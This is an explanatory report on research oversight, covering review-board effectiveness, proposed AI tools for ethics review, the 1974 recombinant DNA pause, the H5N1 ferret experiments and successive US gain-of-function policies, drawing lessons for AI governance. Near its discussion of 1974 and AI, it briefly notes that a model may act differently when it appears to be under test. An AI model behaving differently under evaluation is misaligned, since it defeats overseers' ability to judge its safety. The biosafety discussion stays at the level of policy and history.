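### Whether boards prevent harm

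Nobody knows how many injuries review boards prevent. Abbott and Grady's *A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs* (2011) found 43 studies of American boards. The studies documented much variation, but few tried to measure effectiveness. In 2023, GAO found no validated measure of how well boards protect people.

Counting injuries to research subjects would not be enough to judge review boards. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American hospitals compared two oxygen levels for premature babies, both within accepted guidelines. More babies died at the lower level. OHRP later found that the lead hospital's board had approved a consent form that failed to describe this risk. But the trial also exposed a danger in ordinary care and led pediatricians to change their guidelines. A count of deaths in the trial would miss any babies saved by that change.

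GAO suggested sending boards mock studies with known flaws, having outsiders audit meetings, and asking participants whether they felt protected. HHS discussed such ideas publicly in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure.

Critics argue that review may cause more deaths than it prevents. In *A method to estimate the cost in lives of ethics board review of biomedical research* (2011), Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, multiply the number of lives a treatment would save each year by the length of the delay. If a treatment would save 2,000 people a year and review delays it by six months, they estimate 1,000 deaths from the delay. People can identify a patient who dies in an approved trial but not those who die because a treatment was delayed, so boards have an incentive to be too cautious. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), Schneider adds that boards lack the clear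 rules and fair procedures that normally restrain officials with so much power. Whitney's *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) argues for reforming the boards rather than abolishing them.

Whitney and Schneider's calculation is sound for a treatment that works, if the board caused the delay. But many treatments fail in trials, and delaying a harmful one may protect people. The calculation also leaves out any deaths that boards prevent. It shows that delay can cause deaths, but no one has measured whether boards prevent more deaths than they cause.

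Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, accepts much of the evidence about inconsistency and burden, but in *Institutional Review Boards: Purpose and Challenges* (2015) she still describes independent review as a core protection for participants. The Gelsinger case supports her view, because the researchers had careers and money at stake and participants could not check what they were told. Boards may also prevent harm without leaving a record, as when a researcher drops a risky procedure because he expects the board to object. If Adhesiabloc had been real, the two boards that resisted it would have protected patients, but no statistics would have shown it.

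Defenders can also point out that no study like the one at Tuskegee is known to have begun in the United States since Congress required review boards in 1974. Boards may be part of the reason, but lawsuits, journalism and changes in medical ethics probably are too. The lack of evidence that boards work is no reason to assume they fail, but after half a century it is a serious weakness in a system that can stop other people's work.

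### Language models in review

Some reformers want to use AI to make boards faster and more consistent. *Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models built for individual boards. Developers would fine-tune each model on the ethics literature and the board's records, and let it look up local rules and past decisions. The model would check applications for missing documents and contradictions before the board met, and people would still make the final decision.

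There is little evidence so far on how well AI models can help with ethics review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early test in which four general-purpose models each found several ethical problems in seven case studies but also missed important ones. They call for pilot studies and worry that board members may think less carefully if they believe a model has already done the work. A model trained on a board's past decisions might also repeat the board's mistakes more consistently. Separately, the FDA is exploring AI tools to help it inspect more boards.

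Such a model might well have helped the Pennsylvania board with its paperwork. Given both versions of the protocol, it could have detected that the ammonia limit had risen from 50 to 70 and that the list of changes omitted the increase. It could have found the liver reactions that Wilson left out of his reports only if someone had also given it the laboratory results.

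## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the rules that ended it

Human subjects boards protect the people in a study but do little to protect people who live near the laboratory. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from unrelated species, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and make the public ill. In 1974 they put off the experiments that worried them most. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued rules that sorted experiments by risk.

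Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources in a test tube. The biochemist Maxine Singer (1977) describes a typical experiment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. An enzyme cuts open a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The researcher cuts up another sample of DNA, from any living thing, in the same way. The loose ends stick together, a second enzyme seals them, and the researcher puts the new molecule into a host cell, usually the bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the foreign genes.

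The first alarm was over a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so other biologists worried that escaped bacteria could spread cancer genes. Nobody knew how likely this was. Contaminated polio vaccine had exposed millions of people to SV40 in the 1950s, and Singer reports no sign that it had hurt them, but Berg still gave up the plan.

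By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had an easier method that used plasmids, small rings of DNA found in bacteria. Other laboratories began asking for the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had abandoned, and he recalled being "really shocked".

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA, and Paul Berg formed a committee for the Academy. In July 1974 its 11 members published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that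 can copy itself in bacteria. They also urged caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask scientists to defer that work.

The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a likely end date. Cohen and Boyer, who invented the method, were among the signers who gave up experiments.

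About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) explain in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The safeguards would match each experiment's estimated risk, starting strict and changing as evidence came in. The idea of breeding weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory encouraged the participants. A few experiments would have to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

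### How the 1976 guidelines worked

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it issued on June 23, 1976. According to NIH (1976), they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Each permitted experiment had to meet two requirements. The first was physical containment, on a scale from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory followed ordinary good practice, a P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the rest of the building, and a P4 laboratory was an isolated facility built for the most dangerous germs.

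The second requirement was biological containment, which had three levels for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria or the vector, for instance by making the bacteria depend on special nutrients. They also had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the vector's genes outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals or people.

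The level depended largely on where the foreign DNA came from. These were the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put a mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli* without knowing what each fragment does.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes or humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |
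| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so in practice most such work needed one of the few P4 laboratories. Researchers could qualify for a lower level by purifying the DNA and showing that it was harmless. With a single bird gene purified to 99%, for example, they could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

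The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment. Researchers could not, for example, clone the gene for botulinum toxin or release a modified organism into the environment.

A researcher applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard and propose a containment level. A committee at the researcher's institution certified the laboratory, and the NIH panel that judged the science also checked the risk estimate. If the panel and the researcher could not agree, the case could go to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the national body the Berg letter had requested. This committee also examined the test data for weakened bacteria before the NIH director certified the bacteria.

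The local committees, later called institutional biosafety committees, had a modest role at first because scientists did not want colleagues at their own institutions to second-guess their experiments. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, recalls this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The scientists came to regret the committees' limited role because changes to a project needed approval from NIH, which was slow.

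### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought that within six months the guidelines already needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for revising them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while NIH held hearings, wrote an environmental impact statement and fought lawsuits.

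Opponents sued to stop one experiment meant to measure the risk. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned to put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into a weakened strain of *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria could infect mice. In March 1978 a court let them proceed, and mice fed the bacteria did not become infected. This was good evidence about polyoma in that strain, but not about every combination of genes.

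New guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments and set out a procedure for further changes, which came quickly, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

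The federal guidelines did not bind private companies unless they took federal money. Most chose to comply, according to Johnson. Companies had a reason to avoid the advisory committee, however, because NIH had limited power to keep their trade secrets confidential. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have required licences. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a floor vote. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it after a campaign by biologists including Norton Zinder, another signer of the Berg letter, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

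### The dispute in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The city council held a hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, told its scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not know what their abbreviations stood for, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976).

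In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended it by four months. The city also appointed a review board of residents. Cambridge Day (2026) lists a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician among the members, none with experience in biological research. The board met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

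The council rejected a complete ban proposed by Vellucci and adopted the board's recommendations 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it. It required each institution's committee to include a community member from outside the institution, and it banned experiments that required containment stricter than P3 with EK2. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close it.

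The residents reached a decision that most of the scientists could accept, in less time than NIH took to revise its own rules. That is decent evidence that a lay panel can handle a technical question if it has time to learn, although the board had the NIH guidelines to work from. The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits for biological research. Harvard and MIT probably attracted them more than the ordinance did, but Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, thinks settled rules were part of the appeal.

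### How well the pause worked

Admirers of Asilomar point first to its speed. Federal guidelines came 23 months after the Berg letter, and the scientists acted before anyone was known to have been hurt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", but it lasted only seven months in its original form. Fredrickson writes that by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". Partly for that reason, he issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental statement. The case supports a short voluntary pause followed by binding rules, but it gives much weaker support for relying on goodwill over many years.

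The guidelines were revised, but only after the long freeze. No known public health crisis has come from recombinant DNA. The low risk of the common experiments probably explains this better than the containment does, since NIH later dropped most of the precautions without ill effect. Some of the scientists came to regret the pause and its aftermath. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1977 Berg described the aftermath as "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations. Fredrickson thought that caution had been right given what people knew in 1974, which seems fair because the Berg committee could not have known how the tests would turn out.

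Other critics object to who set the agenda. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff argue that scientists at Asilomar narrowed the discussion to "the risks that scientists know best". The record largely supports this. The Asilomar statement is about accidents and containment, and in July 1976 the advisory committee had one member from public affairs among its biologists and physicians. Fredrickson held a public hearing that February, which some scientists resented, but the public was commenting on rules that scientists had already drafted. Even the Cambridge board had been asked only about public health. The advisory committee did gain 14 members in December 1978, six of whom were not biologists.

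The narrow agenda left out deliberate misuse. In June 1982 the advisory committee decided not to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already did. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty and was secretly using genetic engineering in a large weapons programme. An NIH rule would not have stopped that programme, and the system, which was designed for careless laboratories, had no other means of stopping a determined government.

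### The 2026 draft biosafety policy

The advisory committee later reviewed gene therapy trials, including the one in which Jesse Gelsinger died. HHS proposed removing the committee from the guidelines in 2018, and NIH did so in 2019. The local committees remain, and NIH now wants to change what they review.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, 2026, contains a draft policy to replace the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines. The current guidelines apply when researchers use a particular technique. A laboratory may need its committee's approval to put a new gene into a fairly harmless microbe, while the guidelines do not cover a natural germ that makes people ill. The draft would cover biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural disease agents, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), or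 genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants.

The draft would reduce review of low-risk work. At present, every experiment that needs approval must go to a full committee, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve work such as research on well-known cell lines. Experiments on some new agents not yet classified would need approval from both the local committee and NIH, according to CITI Program (2026), which trains researchers in compliance. Institutions would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours and post incident reports online.

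The draft would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. Companies that receive no NIH money would still be exempt, as they were in 1976, and NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on October 19, and the policy is still a draft.

The current trigger, much like a compute threshold for AI, is easy to check but is a poor indicator of danger. Under the draft, the question at the start of review is harder to answer but matches the risk more closely.

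### Which conditions of 1974 hold for AI

Few laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1974, and the committee of 11 that signed the Berg letter included several of their leaders. Frontier AI is similar, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. These companies may be even easier to identify than the laboratories were, since a frontier training run needs a data centre, while plasmids could be sent by post. But the companies compete with each other, are based in several countries, and do not share a profession as the letter's signers did.

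The clearest difference is that NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, whereas private money pays for most frontier training. A government would therefore need a law like the ones Congress failed to pass in the 1970s, or other leverage over developers, such as its own contracts with them. Cambridge bound private laboratories with an ordinance, but a developer can move a training run to another city more easily than Harvard could move its biology department.

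The commercial stake in 1974 was small but already growing. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the pause, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the safety worries and the business interest to the same experiment, which put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Still, nobody had a product that the seven-month pause could hurt. AI developers have customers, investors and competitors from the start, and a pause could cost them a great deal.

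Biologists could also test many of the hazards they feared, for example by feeding modified bacteria to mice or counting how many survived outside the laboratory, and the results gave them a reason to relax the rules. AI developers can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, and can restrict its access during the test, but they have no measure of containment as definite as one surviving bacterium in 100 million. It is also harder for them to test whether a model would behave safely with more freedom than the test allows, because the model may act differently when it appears to be under test.

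## The H5N1 flu experiments and the gain-of-function funding pause

NIH wrote its recombinant DNA guidelines to prevent accidents, and its advisory committee left deliberate misuse to a weapons treaty. In 2011 two groups of virologists with NIH grants submitted papers reporting that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The work raised concerns about both accidents and misuse, because the virus might have started a pandemic if it escaped or if a reader copied the experiments. Over the next 13 years the government repeatedly changed its rules on who should review such experiments, and when.

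### Two experiments with ferrets

H5N1 mainly infects birds, but people sometimes catch it from poultry. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower than the rate in these confirmed cases, because mild cases often go unnoticed. The virus had not spread in a sustained way from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could.

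Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin separately studied whether H5N1 could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. They used ferrets because flu affects ferrets' airways much as it affects people's. Both groups reported altered viruses that passed between ferrets through the air, which meant that H5N1 could adapt to mammals more easily than many experts had believed. The experiments did not show that the altered viruses would spread among people.

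Both groups worked under strict containment, but no federal policy required anyone to ask beforehand whether the results might help someone cause a pandemic. Government officials began asking when the papers reached *Science* and *Nature*. By then the laboratories had already created the altered viruses and run the risk of an accident, so officials could influence little except publication. Reviewers who first saw an AI model just before its release would be in a similar position.

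### The advisory board's reversal

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the main findings but omit details that would let someone reproduce the viruses. The advice was not binding. But NIH agreed with it, and both journals held the papers, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

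In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work. It lasted about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The signers of the Berg letter had put off their most worrying experiments, but the flu researchers stopped after finishing theirs.

The World Health Organization met to discuss the two studies in February and advised full publication. The authors showed unpublished data there and then revised their papers. Fouchier's virus proved less deadly than early accounts had suggested. It did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, according to a statement from *Science* quoted in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

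The board met again on March 29 and 30 and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' arguments. The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse soon, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between mammals. The minority thought Fouchier's virus probably was both.

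They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose which vaccines to stockpile. It also worried that withholding the findings would damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along a different path, and that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a new strain before it spread.

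Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the majority's advice in April. He noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) that the Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work under its own laws. The government had looked into blocking the paper with export controls. Both papers came out by the end of June.

Six of 18 members with access to a classified briefing still thought one paper was too dangerous to publish, so the decision was a close judgment about uncertain facts. But the members agreed that this was a bad time to make it, and wrote that someone should identify such problems early in a project, "rather than after the research has been conducted".

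### Two lists

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the U.S. government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). It covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Under the policy, two lists determined which projects needed closer review.

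The first list had 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus, the smallpox viruses and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The second had seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread or infect new species, and defeating vaccines or treatments. The policy covered a project if it involved an agent or toxin on the first list and produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce one of the effects on the second. That made 105 possible combinations. Work like the ferret experiments easily met both conditions.

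A project that matched the lists counted as DURC only if someone also judged that others could directly misapply its results to threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a large scale. An experiment might, for example, make a listed bacterium slightly hardier in a way that would not help an attacker. This judgment took a good deal of skill, unlike checking the lists.

Under the 2012 policy, the agency that funded the research made that judgment. It reviewed its current projects and new proposals, and agreed with the institution on a plan to reduce the risks. The plan might change the experiment, tighten security or settle in advance how to publish the results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers, classify the work or withdraw the funding.

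A second policy, released in September 2014, gave universities and other institutions the first decision. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) describes how it worked:

1. A researcher using any of the 15 agents referred the project to a committee at the institution, with an assessment of whether any of the seven effects was likely.
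2. The committee, which had at least five members, decided whether the project was DURC. The institution reported the result to the government within 30 days.
3. For a DURC project, the institution had 90 days to send the funding agency a draft plan for reducing the risks. The agency had 60 more days to finish and approve it.
4. The research could go ahead once an approved plan was in place. The committee then reviewed the plan at least once a year.

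An earlier draft asked researchers only to report which agents they used and left the committee to assess the effects. Some commenters argued that researchers lacked the expertise to assess the effects themselves. Others thought that involving researchers would strengthen the review and show institutions where their staff needed training. The final policy still required researchers to refer all work with a listed agent, so they could not avoid the committee by deciding that their own project was harmless.

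The 2014 policy covered research with the listed agents at any institution that received federal money for life sciences, even if someone else paid for the project. Institutions without such money did not have to follow it.

### The funding pause of 2014

In June 2014, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead. In July, researchers at the FDA found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, but such basic mistakes at federal laboratories made it reasonable to ask what would happen if one of these laboratories mishandled an altered flu virus.

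On October 17, less than a month after the release of the second DURC policy, the White House stopped new funding for some of this research. The pause (U.S. Government, 2014) applied to projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Ordinary tests of natural viruses could continue, as could experiments on isolated genes and computer models.

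The pause was only partial. Researchers working under contract had to stop, while those with existing grants were asked to stop voluntarily, according to a list of frequently asked questions from that November (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and eventually counted 21. They included work on better seasonal flu vaccines, because the pause covered every influenza virus, not just the dangerous strains. NIH later let ten of the 21 continue, which left eight flu projects and three MERS projects on hold, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

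Officials planned to finish a new policy within a year. NSABB was due to deliver its recommendations in about six months but took 19, and HHS did not adopt its new rules until December 2017. The pause had no fixed end date, so each delay prolonged it. *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reported on the day the pause ended that officials still had not decided what to do with the projects on hold.

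### The dispute over risks and benefits

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. In 2014 he and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, estimated the danger. They started with the past rate of accidental infections in high-containment laboratories, about two for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. They assumed that between 5% and 60% of infections with a flu virus altered to spread easily would lead to a wide outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Since a pandemic could kill many millions of people, they put the average toll at 2,000 deaths or more for each year a laboratory did such work.

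Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than the ones in those records because it had extra layers of containment and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that the work would cause a pandemic less than once in billions of years. That is hard to believe, because it depends on several precautions almost never failing together, and people who make one mistake often make another. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures were also uncertain, since they came from laboratories that handled other germs under different conditions.

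During the pause, NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits of the research. Its 2016 report compared altered viruses with natural ones and identified the changes that would increase the danger most. It could not reliably estimate how often accidents would cause outbreaks, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories, and it described the benefits without quantifying them. Officials could use the report to rank experiments by risk, but not to calculate whether an experiment's benefits outweighed its risks.

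Lipsitch argued that scientists could get most of the benefits from safer work, such as studying natural strains or viral proteins that cannot cause an infection. Defenders of gain-of-function research said that only experiments on a whole virus can show whether a set of changes makes it spread. The ferret experiments lend this argument some support, because they answered a question that had divided experts. The practical benefits are harder to establish. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes interviews with eight specialists, seven of whom thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

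The split is notable 14 years after the H5N1 papers, although the eight people were chosen for their range of opinions and are not a representative sample. One of the four who saw a practical benefit said that such research had helped scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus in cells to test a vaccine. One of the others argued that companies develop vaccines against diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a laboratory-made strain will ever appear there. H5N1 has since spread to American dairy cattle. Researchers now examine samples of it for changes that might help it spread among people, and the ferret experiments gave them some idea of what to look for. GAO does not identify any outbreak that this knowledge helped to stop.

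In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research, though some of that literature raised the possibility that COVID-19 did. One of the eight specialists was convinced that it did, and another considered it possible. Without better evidence on either side, a reviewer would have to compare a small and disputed chance of a catastrophe with benefits that are real but mostly indirect.

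### The P3CO committee

In 2016 NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review. It recommended that specialists from several fields examine that part before the government paid for it. HHS adopted this idea on December 19, 2017, in its Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The board had also asked the government to find ways to oversee privately funded work, but the framework applied only to projects seeking HHS money.

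The framework covered research that would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The framework excluded natural viruses, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and work to produce vaccines.

A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the funding agency thought it might meet the definition, the agency referred it to a committee run by what is now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS. The committee applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks to society, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident. Unlike a human subjects board, it was mainly concerned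 with danger to people outside the study. The agency could reject the committee's recommendation.

Only four projects ever reached the committee, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research. ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcomes:

| Year referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9, another bird flu | Funded with added conditions |
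| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded with added conditions |
| 2019 | Part of a programme of flu research centers | Funded without the disputed experiments |
| 2024 | Not public | Not funded |

The committee objected to the disputed work in two of the four projects, so it did not approve everything automatically. But it could only review what an agency sent it. NIH supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving agents on the DURC list. Most probably had nothing to do with making a pathogen more dangerous, but nobody outside the agencies could check how many should have gone to the committee.

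GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the framework did not define how likely a dangerous result had to be for an agency to "reasonably" anticipate it. One specialist told GAO that some people would refer a project if the dangerous result was more likely than not, and others only if it was certain. NIAID's own guidance told staff to refer doubtful cases. A rule for AI training that depended on what a developer could reasonably anticipate would have the same weakness.

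One NIH grant shows how much depended on this phrase. The EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, proposed to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. NIH decided that the project was outside the framework because nobody had shown that those particular viruses could infect humans, and it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. After learning from a progress report that the researchers had built hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition to the grant that they stop that work if the hybrids grew much better than expected. The condition was sensible, but it came from the agency that had chosen the project, and the committee never saw it.

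Critics also objected because HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of the committee's members, or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over gain-of-function research, and that open discussion could expose researchers' unpublished ideas. Those are good reasons to withhold some information, but GAO pointed out that HHS could have described the members' expertise without naming them.

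The secrecy makes even the small public record hard to interpret. NIH and HHS officials told GAO that the committee had found the 2019 project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH had then funded a version without the disputed experiments. According to ASPR, the committee found those experiments unacceptable as proposed. Either way, the experiments did not get funding, but the accounts differ on whether the committee or NIH stopped them.

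### What the lists missed

The DURC list of 15 agents omitted all coronaviruses, including MERS and SARS, even though SARS had killed more than 770 people in 2003. A laboratory could therefore make a coronavirus more transmissible without triggering either DURC policy, although the funding pause and later P3CO might still apply.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess certain dangerous germs, had a longer list that included the original SARS virus. Unlike the other policies, it covered laboratories with only private funding. When COVID-19 arrived, CDC decided not to add the new coronavirus. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every patient sample that contained the virus, and only registered laboratories could have worked on treatments. The law let CDC waive such requirements in an emergency for no more than 60 days, far too short for that pandemic.

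In November 2021, CDC added hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to its list of regulated agents, after an official at one institution voluntarily told the agency about a planned experiment. The following year, researchers at Boston University combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The new entry, written to fit the earlier experiment, did not cover their work because they used nothing from the SARS virus.

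The P3CO framework defined the pathogens it covered instead of listing them by name. In a 2023 draft quoted in Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, NSABB warned that the definition could still cause officials to overlook some dangerous work, because it required a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. A virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions if it spreads widely enough.

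One person who commented on the DURC policy before 2014 suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any life sciences research that might have one of the seven effects. This would have covered coronaviruses, including undiscovered ones, but it would also have required every microbiologist, even those working on yeast, to consider the seven effects. Officials kept the 15 agents because such reviews would be new to many institutions, and promised to reconsider after the policy took effect. A short list was a fair start, but officials left it unchanged for almost ten years.

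### The 2024 policy and the Senate bill

In May 2024 the Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to replace both DURC policies and P3CO. It expanded the list of agents to include everything the Select Agent Program controls and many other dangerous microbes, and the list of effects from seven to nine. A second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not they were listed, and no longer required them to be "highly" virulent. Researchers would still identify their own projects first, and the funding agency would still make the final decision. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and a stricter policy followed in 2026.

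Senator Rand Paul wanted to take the decision away from the funding agencies. His *Risky Research Review Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2024, would have created an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. With the Senate's consent, the president would have appointed its nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could have joined, and no more than four members at a time could have had past or present ties to a group of agencies that included NIAID and the Department of Defense. The president could have removed members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

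The bill addressed the complaint that agencies were judging their own grants, but it covered far more research than P3CO had. Its definition of high-risk research included collecting or monitoring potential pandemic pathogens, and its definition of those pathogens included some of "low" virulence. A team that only wanted to test wild birds for flu might have had to go through the board, so the board's nine members could have faced a long queue of fairly safe projects. The bill also applied only to federal funding. It did not become law, but members of both chambers introduced bills for a similar board in March 2025.

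## The 2026 United States ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, he suspended federal funding for this research and gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement took more than 14 months.

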